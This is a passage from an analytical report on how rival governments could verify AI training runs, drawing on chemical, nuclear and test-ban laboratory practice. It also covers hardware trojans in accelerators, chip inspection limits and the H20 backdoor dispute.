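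The two sides would struggle to examine such a facility down to its chips. The system overview recommends that researchers largely give up on building AI chips that two rivals both trust. It instead proposes placing at least three small clusters inside the inspected party's data centre, one trusted by the party, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The clusters come from separate supply chains and receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves until their verdicts agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a data centre's network traffic. Devices on the cables hash all passing traffic, and the inspected party must later deliver the records the auditor picks to a privacy-preserving facility for checking.

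If all three clusters must agree, no single operator can fake a result, but any of them can block one. A guilty party could always use its cluster to block a finding of mismatch. Under the overview's design this would start an investigation, so the party would gain time but would not be cleared. A majority vote would remove the veto, but it would give the third party nearly all the power, because the inspected party would be very unlikely to vote against itself and a dishonest inspector would always report a mismatch.

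The third party must therefore be hard to bribe or threaten, and it needs its own chips. A neutral country would probably have to buy them from American or Chinese companies, in which case it could vouch for the staff and the building but not for the chips. International laboratories that test samples for rival states have to earn the same kind of trust, but the third party would also be handling trade secrets small enough to fit on a disk.

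Size is another problem. The overview describes an evaluation room as small as three server racks, which suits spot checks of a model's answers better than replays of training. A single facility with 600 chips could keep up with replaying 3% of a 20,000-chip run, but three independent clusters would need 1,800 chips in total, or 25 of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks. The host would have to shield and guard all of them to the stricter standard.

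### Plan A and the amount left secret

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. It recommends actions by the American and Chinese governments that would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the core of the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI.

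Plan A uses replay mainly to confirm that data centres whose operators claim to be serving users aren't secretly training new models. Taps on the cables record what enters and leaves each rack, and a replay server recomputes a sample of the outputs from the inputs. Only the inspector needs to trust that server, so this is the third arrangement, which gives the inspector the same knowledge and carries the same risk of theft. Critics of the plan say that the server would probably expose training methods and users' private messages. The plan's defenders reply that in its standard version much of the research would be open anyway. They accept that, for any version that keeps more secrets, the most such a server could leak is still an unsolved question.

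In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader opposed that openness, arguing that free publication would speed the discovery of dangerous methods. The reader proposed limiting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and permanently stationing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then have any dangerous method and could use it in secret.

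These choices change what a replay room has to protect. If research were public, the room would mainly have to protect weights and private data, and a leak of a kilobit a second might be tolerable for the weights. If foreign researchers were already inside the laboratories, hiding training methods from the inspector's machine would serve little purpose. But a treaty could also leave each side's methods secret, which seems more likely while the two governments have agreed to little more than an exchange of views. The inspector's machine would then have to run in a room that lets out almost no information except the machine's verdict.

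## How international laboratories check samples for rival states

Governments that distrust each other already share laboratories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests samples for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work on chemical arms, and the body preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty looks for radioactive traces of explosions. Laboratories in the United States, China and Russia belong to all three networks. These organisations have long experience of producing results that both sides accept even when one dislikes them, as a replay facility would have to do. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also draw on past cooperation to ask how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments, and they stress that the proposed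 methods vary in maturity.

### A sample's month on the road

In January 2003 the OPCW ran an exercise to test whether it could send a sample abroad for analysis and trust the result. *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (OPCW, 2003) describes the process day by day. A laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid containing a chemical controlled by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The team leader collected it, asked the Director-General by fax for permission to send it abroad, divided it among several vials and sealed them in a transport container.

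The leader also described the liquid over a secure phone line to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. While the container was in transit, chemists there made two kinds of decoy, both of which had to look exactly like the real sample. One was a control, which held a known chemical at a known concentration. The other was a blank, a similar liquid with no controlled chemical in it.

The container reached the Dutch laboratory at half past midnight on 30 January. In the morning the chemists checked the seals, weighed the vials and packed three boxes, each with one real vial, one control and one blank. The boxes went under fibre-optic seals to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States, and two spare vials of the real sample stayed in a secure archive.

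All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and found nothing in the blank. All three found the same controlled chemical in the real sample. One also found a second controlled chemical after heavily concentrating the liquid. The OPCW had set a reporting limit of 1 to 10 parts per million. Without such a limit, the most sensitive laboratory would often seem to contradict the others.

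The laboratories had 14 days to report. The OPCW counted all three reports as on time, although its chronology shows two of them reaching the Director-General 17 and 18 days after the samples arrived. Four weeks passed between splitting the sample and receiving the last report. Transport caused much of the delay. One flight left three days late because an airport clearance hadn't come through, and the rules let any airline or pilot refuse such cargo. The exercise also showed that the Dutch laboratory would need guards around the clock whenever it held real samples.

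In a real inspection, the team divides each sample into eight portions, according to the OPCW's description of its methods. The inspected state keeps one as a reference, the inspectors use two on site, and five remain for analysis elsewhere. Any sample that leaves the site goes to at least two independent laboratories. Companies can ask the inspectors to run the instruments in a restricted mode that compares the sample only with the OPCW's own library of controlled chemicals. This protects trade secrets but limits how fully the chemists can identify what is in the sample.

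Decoys can mislead people if someone reveals a result without knowing which vial it came from. In April 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own chemists had added a precursor of BZ to the control sample. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation doesn't disclose which laboratories work on which case and binds them all to confidentiality.

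### Earning and losing a place

The OPCW sends real samples only to laboratories it has designated. Any member state can nominate a laboratory, which needs a quality system accredited to ISO 17025, the usual international standard for testing laboratories, and a good record in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples whose contents only the organisers know. Under the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have taken at least three of the last five tests, and its latest three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Once designated, it must normally take a test every calendar year.

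The test that ended in March 2026 had seven chemicals hidden in its samples. OPCW (2026) reported that 12 of the 25 graded participants identified all seven with enough supporting data and got an A. Eight missed one and got a B, and five of them missed the same compound. The Hungarian army's laboratory named all seven correctly but got a D because its data weren't good enough to support any of them. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter the next test.

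A false alarm counts more heavily. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F, the lowest grade, according to *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), written by the head of Türkiye's designated laboratory. For tests on blood and other biomedical samples, OPCW (2024) lists the grades that lead to a temporary suspension but does not include false positives, which suggests that they carry a harsher penalty.

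In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 countries, four of them suspended. Judging by the grades, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. A suspended laboratory gets no real samples until it qualifies again. Both Chinese laboratories, both Russian ones, the Iranian one and America's Lawrence Livermore all got an A in the latest test.

The laboratories also help run the tests for one another. A South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples for the latest test, and a Spanish one reviewed the results. For the 2026 biomedical test, the OPCW chose a British government laboratory to help make the samples and a laboratory of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to help evaluate the answers (OPCW, 2025), so a Chinese military institute helps mark other countries' work under rules that all of them accept. Participants get 15 days from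 opening the samples to report their results, according to a scientist at the British laboratory quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

### Uranium, plutonium and agreed error

IAEA inspectors take two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples, such as a uranium fuel pellet, show whether a plant's records of its nuclear material are right. Environmental samples, mostly cotton cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces, can pick up particles that reveal undeclared work. The inspectors seal the samples, and the IAEA replaces the name of the site with a code before sending them to an outside laboratory.

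The IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, handle nearly all the nuclear material samples but have room for no more than 20% of the environmental ones, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The rest go to laboratories in member states. By June 2025 the network had 26 laboratories, run by 13 countries and the European Commission (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). The IAEA regularly has them measure the same material and compares the results, and it tracks delays at every stage from collection to analysis. Britain has two of the laboratories. Its national nuclear laboratory runs one at Preston (UKNNL, 2026), and the other is at Aldermaston, where Britain also designs its nuclear warheads.

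The IAEA analyses some samples on site instead of shipping them. It jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan for nuclear material collected there, and it has portable equipment for measuring samples at enrichment plants.

Nuclear accounting requires measuring how much material is present, while a chemical test usually only has to show whether a substance is there. Two honest laboratories will get slightly different amounts, so the IAEA publishes the measurement uncertainty that a competent laboratory should be able to achieve. The latest edition, *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), gives values that each apply to one method and one type of material under ordinary working conditions. The values serve as targets and a common reference, and are not legally binding.

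The values come from more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which a plant declared a figure and an inspector independently measured the same material. IAEA analysts estimate the errors from the scatter in these pairs. Specialists from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review the estimates and agree on the final values.

Each value has a random part, which varies from one measurement to the next, and a systematic part, which stays the same, as when a scale always reads slightly heavy. Suppose the plant and the inspector each have a random error of 0.1% and a systematic error of 0.1%. The typical gap between their figures is then

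$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.2\%$$

If the inspector treats gaps more than three times the typical size as suspicious, the alarm threshold is 0.6%. Averaging 25 samples cuts each random error to 0.02% but doesn't reduce the systematic errors, so the typical gap falls only to about 0.14%. Beyond a certain point, more sampling won't expose someone who takes slightly less than the systematic errors can hide.

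European specialists published the first list of target values in 1979. The IAEA issued its own in 1993 and revised it for 2000 and 2010, and work on the 2022 edition began with meetings in 2019. Richet's *International Target Values* describes a plan to review the values continuously instead.

### Air filters and the test ban

The nuclear test ban treaty has not come into force, but most of its monitoring network is already running. The treaty provides for 80 stations that draw air through a filter for a day to catch radioactive dust. The filter then sits for up to a day while natural radioactivity fades, and station staff or an automatic system measures its gamma rays for about another day. The readings reach a data centre in Vienna within about three days of the start of collection.

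The treaty also names 16 laboratories, including one each in the United States, China and Russia. If a filter shows several man-made radioactive substances and at least one is a product of nuclear fission, the station splits the filter and sends the pieces to two of these laboratories. The laboratories also remeasure routine filters to check that the stations' detectors work, and take proficiency tests themselves. The stations make the first measurement automatically in their host countries, and the laboratories are there to confirm or correct it.

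### Where a training segment differs from a vial

A foreign laboratory can learn a little about a plant from a vial of its liquid, but a checkpoint is the product itself, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Theft would also be harder to detect. The OPCW's chemists weighed the vials on arrival, which would show if someone had removed some of the liquid, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original file unchanged. Labelling samples with codes, as the IAEA does to hide where a cloth came from, doesn't help much either, because only a few companies train models of the largest size and a model's structure would often show which company trained it. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem, and use an information barrier that shows them only a yes or a no.

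When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it added the condition that no sample collected in the United States may leave the country for analysis. The United States has two designated laboratories, so it could analyse a sample twice at home, but it would then be judging its own samples. Given that condition, the Senate seems unlikely to let a company's model weights go to a neutral laboratory abroad. The jointly run laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan is a better precedent, because it analyses samples in the inspected country. A jointly run replay facility on the inspected party's soil would likewise keep the weights in the country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

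The chemists' instruments are also easier to trust. A sample contains the same chemical whichever company made the mass spectrometer, so a laboratory that doubts one machine can buy another make or use a different technique. The OPCW checked its decoys with three techniques in 2003. An exact replay has to run on chips from the same manufacturer as the original run, so sending a segment to two laboratories would expose a bad operator or a broken card, but not a flaw that the manufacturer had put into every chip.

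When a mass spectrometer wears out, its replacement can measure old samples, and the IAEA can still use measurements from 30 years ago to estimate errors. A replay laboratory, however, would have to maintain its old chips and keep buying new ones. The IAEA would struggle to pay for that out of its ordinary budget. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps spending flat in cash terms despite rising demand, and its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that new capabilities depend heavily on contributions from member states. Britain's support programme delivered a little over £5 million between 2021 and 2024. At $30,000 each, the chips for a 600-chip replay facility would cost $18 million, not including the cost of building the room.

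### Blind segments

Splitting a sample is easier with files than with chemicals, because two facilities can receive identical copies and a hash proves that they match. However, analysing each segment twice doubles the cost, and with only two facilities everyone would know where the segments went. The OPCW can choose among 25 active laboratories and keep its choice secret, which makes it hard to know whom to bribe.

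The OPCW's three vials have counterparts in replay:

| In the chemist's box | Right answer | In the replay room | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sample | Unknown | A segment that the inspector has chosen | Unknown |
| Control, with a known chemical added | Chemical found | A segment with one batch of training data secretly changed | Mismatch |
| Blank, with no controlled chemical | Nothing found | A segment that another facility has already matched | Match |

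A control has to look like a real segment, so the changed segment should come from the party's own run. A rigged machine could easily detect a public model of a different size. But the replay machines normally check the data against the party's commitment, and a changed batch would fail that check. A separate device at the entrance to the room would have to check the hashes, change the batch and pass the data on. Both sides would need to trust this device, but it would be far simpler than an AI chip.

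The control works because a changed batch should produce weights that differ from the declared ones. A machine that ignored the data and wrote out the declared result would report a match on the control, which would expose the fraud. If a facility falsely reports a match on a random 10% of its segments, 30 controls have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If it does so on 1% of segments, the chance is 26%. Controls would miss a rigged chip that trains correctly on the data and then adds a hidden change to the weights, because the changed batch would still alter the final weights and the machine would correctly report a mismatch. Only a chip without the flaw would reveal the hidden change.

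The replay machines also shouldn't have access to the declared hash, so that a laboratory can't simply copy it. The hash they compute shouldn't leave the room either, because a rigged machine could leak 256 bits of other data in its place. Another simple device inside the room therefore has to hold the declared hash, compare it with the computed one, and output only a verdict. That device should also remove the controls from the results before anyone outside sees them. Otherwise a leaked mismatch on a control could become a public accusation, as the BZ result did.

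Facilities could qualify in much the same way as chemical laboratories. Before handling a real run, each would replay segments of a public model's training run, some of them altered, and would need several correct results in a row. A facility that reported a false match or a false mismatch would lose its status until it explained the cause. The chemists' rule that a result needs supporting data would be harder to adopt, because the evidence for a mismatch, such as the first operation that went wrong, may reveal part of the training method. The staged disclosures proposed for telling faults from cheating would also suit this evidence.

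### Error limits for each chip family

When the replay runs on matched hardware, the error limit is zero, apart from hardware faults. When it runs on a different chip family, the two sides need something like the IAEA's target values, agreed before any dispute. The equivalent of the IAEA's paired measurements would be to train the same public models for short stretches on both kinds of chip, thousands of times, and publish a table of the spread in results. The table would need a separate entry for each pair of chip families, number format and type of model, and possibly for each major software version. Turning that spread into a pass mark for a real run is a separate problem.

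The IAEA has updated its error limits about once a decade, while a chip generation lasts about two years. The two sides would have to agree on limits for a new chip within months of its release, or wait to use it in declared runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree on whether verification hardware built into the chips is feasible between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The two sides could start agreeing on error limits sooner, because they can use chips they already have.

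A party also gains from a wide limit, since it leaves more room to cheat. The IAEA has many plants and laboratories to compare, so a careless one stands out. But a chip family usually has one maker, and if that company released noisy kernels, all the measurements for its chips would be noisy. To guard against this, the inspector can run short tests in much higher precision on ordinary processors, which is slow but gives an answer close to exact arithmetic. Comparing each chip's result with that answer would show which chip contributes more to the gap between them. The treaty could then require the side with the noisier chip to use better kernels before allowing a wider limit.

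## Tampered chips and the limits of inspecting them

Comparing a chip's results with high-precision arithmetic exposes careless rounding, but not a chip that computes correctly in every test and goes wrong only on one particular input. A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip during its design or manufacture. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, explain that a trojan can alter a chip's logic, make it less reliable or open a covert channel for data. A software update can't remove the trojan because it is part of the silicon, and it may do nothing until a rare condition triggers it.

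Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a tampered chip. If a chip misbehaves on just one value of a 64-bit input, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try all 2^64.

### False matches and leaks

A trojan in a chip could produce a false match, which is the inspector's concern, or leak information, which is the inspected party's concern. Which risk each side faces depends as much on whose industry made the chips as on who guards the building.

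A Chinese inspector who replays an American run on Nvidia chips has to worry about false matches, because the chips' designer belongs to the inspected side. Taking custody of the chips or buying others on the open market doesn't remove this risk, since every card has the same design. The American company faces little new risk from a chip it already trains on. An American inspector who replays a Chinese run on Huawei's Ascend chips has the same problem as the Chinese inspector.

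When the chips come from the inspector's side, the inspected party has to worry about tampering. Chinese companies, for example, have trained models on Nvidia chips. If an American inspector replayed one of those runs, the Chinese company would have to worry about leaks, even if the replay ran on its own cluster with its own staff in charge. The same worry arises wherever the inspector supplies the machines. In a joint facility, each side would have to accept chips from the other's industry, so both would have to worry about tampering.

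A sealed room that releases one bit per segment limits what a trojan can leak. Shielding doesn't stop a false "match", though, because the room is designed to release that answer. The inspector's fear of a false match is therefore harder to remove than the fear of a leak.

Baker and colleagues think strong hardware checks matter most when the inspected party operates the chips and they come from suppliers the inspector distrusts. An inspector that runs its own machines can buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same work on devices from several suppliers to catch a backdoor that only one of them has. Exact replay needs a matching chip, which only one company makes, so the inspector can't compare devices from several suppliers. If that company belongs to the other side, the inspector can't buy from a supplier it trusts either. The inspector still controls what else reaches the machines,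 which removes some ways of setting off a trojan.

### From the design office to the loading dock

A study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security found openings for tampering at every step of chip manufacture, according to IHP's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), a summary from the German microelectronics institute that carried it out. The companies involved differ greatly between the American and the Chinese chips:

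| Stage | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, mostly with American design software | HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary |
| Fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan and more recently in Arizona | SMIC, in mainland China; TSMC made the dies in some earlier Ascends |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korean memory from stockpiles, with Chinese memory taking over |
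| Packaging | TSMC and contractors in Asia and the United States | Mostly Chinese contractors |
| Firmware | Nvidia writes and signs it | Huawei writes and signs it |
| Delivery | Mostly Taiwanese server makers, then distributors | Huawei and its Chinese partners |

An American inspector has to assume that the Chinese government could interfere with Huawei's Ascend chips at nearly every stage of production. American sanctions have made this more likely by pushing Huawei towards domestic suppliers. Nvidia's supply chain includes companies in several countries, so a conspiracy across all of it would be harder, but a saboteur wouldn't need the whole chain. Nvidia, an American company, owns the design and firmware, and a Chinese inspector would suspect that Washington could pressure it.

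Chips can also be tampered with during manufacturing, even without either government's involvement. Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send a finished layout file to a foundry. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to that file, such as a foundry employee or someone who intercepts the transfer, could swap a few components without anyone at the foundry noticing.

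Firmware is the easiest part of a chip to tamper with late, because the maker can change it after selling the chip. A facility could freeze the firmware version before the run and check its hash, but the chip's own startup code usually does the checking, and malicious startup code could falsely report a match. Baker and colleagues suggest removing the layers of a sample chip and scanning the memory that holds the first piece of startup code. Some of that code is burned in at the factory, so no later update can repair it.

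Someone could also tamper with the chips during delivery. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance implants. Drawing the replay chips at random from racks already in service reduces this risk too.

### What a microscope can find

The most direct way to find a trojan is to open the chip and compare it with its design. In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues in Germany and Belgium tested how well this works on four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the method. The researchers had the original design files but couldn't alter finished silicon, so one of them made small changes to the files instead. His colleagues then compared each chip with its file, without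 knowing what he had changed or where.

Researchers stripped the chips with chemicals and mechanical polishing, then used a scanning electron microscope to take thousands of pictures of the lowest layers. Those layers hold the standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each carry out one logical operation. Software aligned the pictures with the design file and compared them cell by cell.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million. Dust caused problems throughout, and a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

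Inspecting an AI accelerator would take far more work. The area inspected was only about two square millimetres, according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*, and the 65-nanometre chip alone took 4,225 pictures. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same number of pictures per square millimetre, its lowest layers would take about 1.7 million, and its much finer features would need more. There would also be more false alarms to check. If an H100 had a billion standard cells, which is probably a low guess for a chip with 80 billion transistors, one false alarm per 3,000 cells would leave an inspector with more than 300,000 cells to examine by hand.

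It was also unclear whether the three misses came from poor pictures, which can be fixed with money, or from the cells themselves. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues averaged 50 examples of each cell type from the same images to remove dust and noise. They then scored how closely the connection patterns of different types matched, where 1 means identical. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three chips with larger features and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip.

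All four chips contained pairs of cells that do different things but look almost the same. Five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip had identical patterns. Swapping one cell in such a pair for the other would not show up in this kind of image, however carefully the laboratory worked. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better imaging alone won't solve the problem, and they predict that it will get worse as features shrink. Their evidence for the trend is a single 28-nanometre chip, but today's AI chips have much smaller features.

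The new scoring method from the same work caught every change in the original experiment, including the three that the first team had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. Designers can also avoid the twins. When Dorschel and colleagues removed the nine types of cell involved from a 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. Any swap would then show up in the image as a visibly different cell. Treaty parties could ask chipmakers to do this for future accelerators, but it would not help with chips already in service.

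Microscopes that reveal how the silicon was chemically treated could distinguish some tampered chips from genuine ones that otherwise look the same, but scanning a whole chip this way would be slow and expensive. Careful design won't remove every weakness either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, with 23 chip designers between them, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three security experts looked for ways to attack them. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

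### Destroying some chips to vouch for the rest

Taking a chip apart to examine it under a microscope destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips carry a trojan and inspectors destroy n chips at random, the chance of opening at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for replaying segments. If 1% of the chips are altered, destroying 300 gives about a 95% chance, as it does with segments.

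Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, not including the microscope. That is half the price of the 600 chips the facility would use. If only one chip in 1,000 were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 for the same 95% chance of finding one. And if the facility could no longer buy an old generation of chip, every chip destroyed would come out of its spares.

Sampling works worst against a single altered chip. The chance of finding it equals the share of chips destroyed for inspection, so a 95% chance requires destroying 95% of them. Rerunning a segment of the training run on different cards would expose a single bad chip that changes the result, but not one that computes correctly while leaking information.

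Baker and colleagues worked out how inspectors might search large numbers of chips for backdoors. Inspectors would take a random sample, remove each chip's layers, scan them and check the circuit, or else watch the chips being made. They would first confirm that the manufactured layout matches the one the maker declared, and then that the declared layout matches the intended circuit, with nothing added. Companies already reverse-engineer chips this way to investigate failures and fight patent cases, but not at the scale or speed a treaty would need.

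Chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues propose splitting the work. A laboratory could strip 100 copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scan them all at once. It could also work on many samples together, or scan each layer with many electron beams. Together, these methods require more money and more chips.

They also suggest scanning only the parts that matter, such as a small security module. This suits chips that sign certificates of what they ran, because the inspector mainly relies on the signing module. In a replay chip, however, the weights and data pass through the arithmetic units, the memory controllers and the links between chips. A trojan in any of these could affect the result or leak information, so the inspector would have to scan nearly the whole chip.

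### When every chip has the same flaw

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they open one. If they recognise it only with probability d, the chance of success falls to

$$1 - (1 - f d)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are tampered with, and inspectors open 300 and have a one-in-two chance of spotting the tampering in each altered chip, their chance of catching at least one is 78%, compared with 95% if they never missed. The true chance is lower when the misses have a common cause. Opening more chips makes up for misses caused by dust, because dust lands on different cells in different chips. But if the altered cell looks exactly like the right one, inspectors will miss it in every chip they open.

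A trojan in the design itself is worse. Every chip then carries it, so f is 1, but inspectors compare the chips with a design file that contains the trojan too, so they find no difference. Comparing chips with one another or rerunning the segment on other cards of the same design doesn't reveal it either. In the formula d is zero, so destroying 3,000 chips to inspect them is no more likely to expose the trojan than destroying one.

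Puschner, Becker and colleagues knew their design files were right, and Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer whose files someone tampers with later. That assumption is sensible for a company that worries about its foundry, but it fails between rival states, where the designer is the company the inspector distrusts most. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often treats only the manufacturer as untrusted. They found little research on cases where the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user could all be working together under government direction.

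An inspector would then have to read the design itself to check that it contains no backdoor. This would require Nvidia or Huawei to hand over its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may be less damaging than it seems, since much of the leading chip designs has reportedly been stolen already and customers may value a product that outsiders have checked. Mathematical proofs that a circuit does only what its specification allows are practical for small, simple designs, but accelerators are large and complex. The inspector could also repeat the maker's conversion from source code to layout, but modern design software runs on 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip and may not give the same layout twice.

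A universal trojan seems unlikely because it would sit in every chip the maker sold, including those of customers with skilled security teams, and its discovery would ruin the maker's business abroad. Nvidia, which sells around the world, has more to lose than Huawei, whose Ascend customers are mostly Chinese. Engineers who finished a chip in 2022 also probably didn't design a trojan to defeat treaty inspections that nobody had yet agreed to. But a general backdoor could still serve that purpose, and the timing argument gets weaker with each chip generation designed after replay becomes a real prospect.

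The remaining options are to repeat the work on another maker's chip, or to arrange the calculation so that the result can be trusted even if the chip has been tampered with.

### China's questions about the H20

China has already alleged that an American chip has a backdoor. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator wanted an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. The regulator claimed, citing unnamed American AI experts, that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China.

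An Nvidia spokesperson denied this, telling the Associated Press that the company's chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that GPUs shouldn't have such features even if lawmakers ask for them.

Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator acted partly because US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions. So a proposal in Congress raised suspicion about chips that Nvidia had already designed. Nvidia can't show that a design has no hidden function without opening it to inspection, and a foreign regulator that finds nothing might have looked in the wrong place.

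A government that could remotely shut down the chips in a replay facility could stop an inspection it expected to fail, even though the shutdown would not forge a result or leak a secret. Keeping the machines off outside networks would block most ways of sending the shutdown command.

### Location tracking on exported chips

The proposal that worried the Chinese regulator, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming law. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. This version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures,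 including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit, and wants random inspections instead. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached banned users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

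The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits.

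Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill's supporters needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with two others that restrict sales. As of 4 December the measure was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the final package. Congress has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

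A tracking rule would be public and customers would know about it, so it wouldn't be a backdoor. But once American law required Nvidia to build a disclosed function into its chips, a Chinese inspector would find it harder to believe that they had no hidden ones. The American case for the rule is that chip smuggling is a real problem, and that a treaty that counts chips would benefit from knowing where they are.

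Location pings, the most demanding form of tracking, would also conflict with a sealed replay room. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A chip in a shielded room with no outside connection can't reply, and adding a connection would open the kind of channel the room is meant to prevent. If the rule reaches American chips at a joint facility abroad, audits would suit the facility much better than pings, because inspectors from both sides would already be there to count the chips.

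## Getting a reliable result from chips one side distrusts

Nuclear arms control has dealt with distrusted electronics since the 1980s. Under a treaty that retires warheads, inspectors need to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead before its owner takes it apart. A detector can recognise a warhead by the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. But the same readings would help an inspector work out the amount and arrangement of plutonium or uranium in the weapon, which every nuclear state keeps secret.

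An information barrier is meant to solve this by analysing the full readings inside a closed box and showing only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two requirements that such a device must meet at once. Certification means satisfying the host, which owns the warhead, that the device leaks nothing, even when it breaks down. Authentication means satisfying the inspector that the result comes from a true measurement and that the host has built in no hidden switch. A researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine always show a green light. A replay facility must meet the same two requirements, with model weights in place of the warhead.

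### Who holds the box before and after

The first design came from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) starts from an imaginary inspector who sees everything, sends out one bit of information and then forgets the whole visit. CIVET replaces that inspector with a computer.

Sastre noticed that a leaked design is lost immediately and permanently, while inspectors lose little if they discover cheating a few days late. The host therefore has the device to itself before the measurement and can take it apart to look for transmitters. Inspectors watch the device from its arrival at the site until the measurement ends. They then take it home with the software discs and accept the result only after checking both for tampering. The roles swap when it is the other country's turn. The measurement always takes the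 same time, so its length reveals nothing, and the computer keeps no data when switched off.

The small devices in a replay room, such as the one that compares hashes, could follow this routine, but the accelerators couldn't. Their servers contain drives and firmware memory that retain data, so once the servers had held the inspected party's weights, that party would be unlikely to let the inspector take them away.

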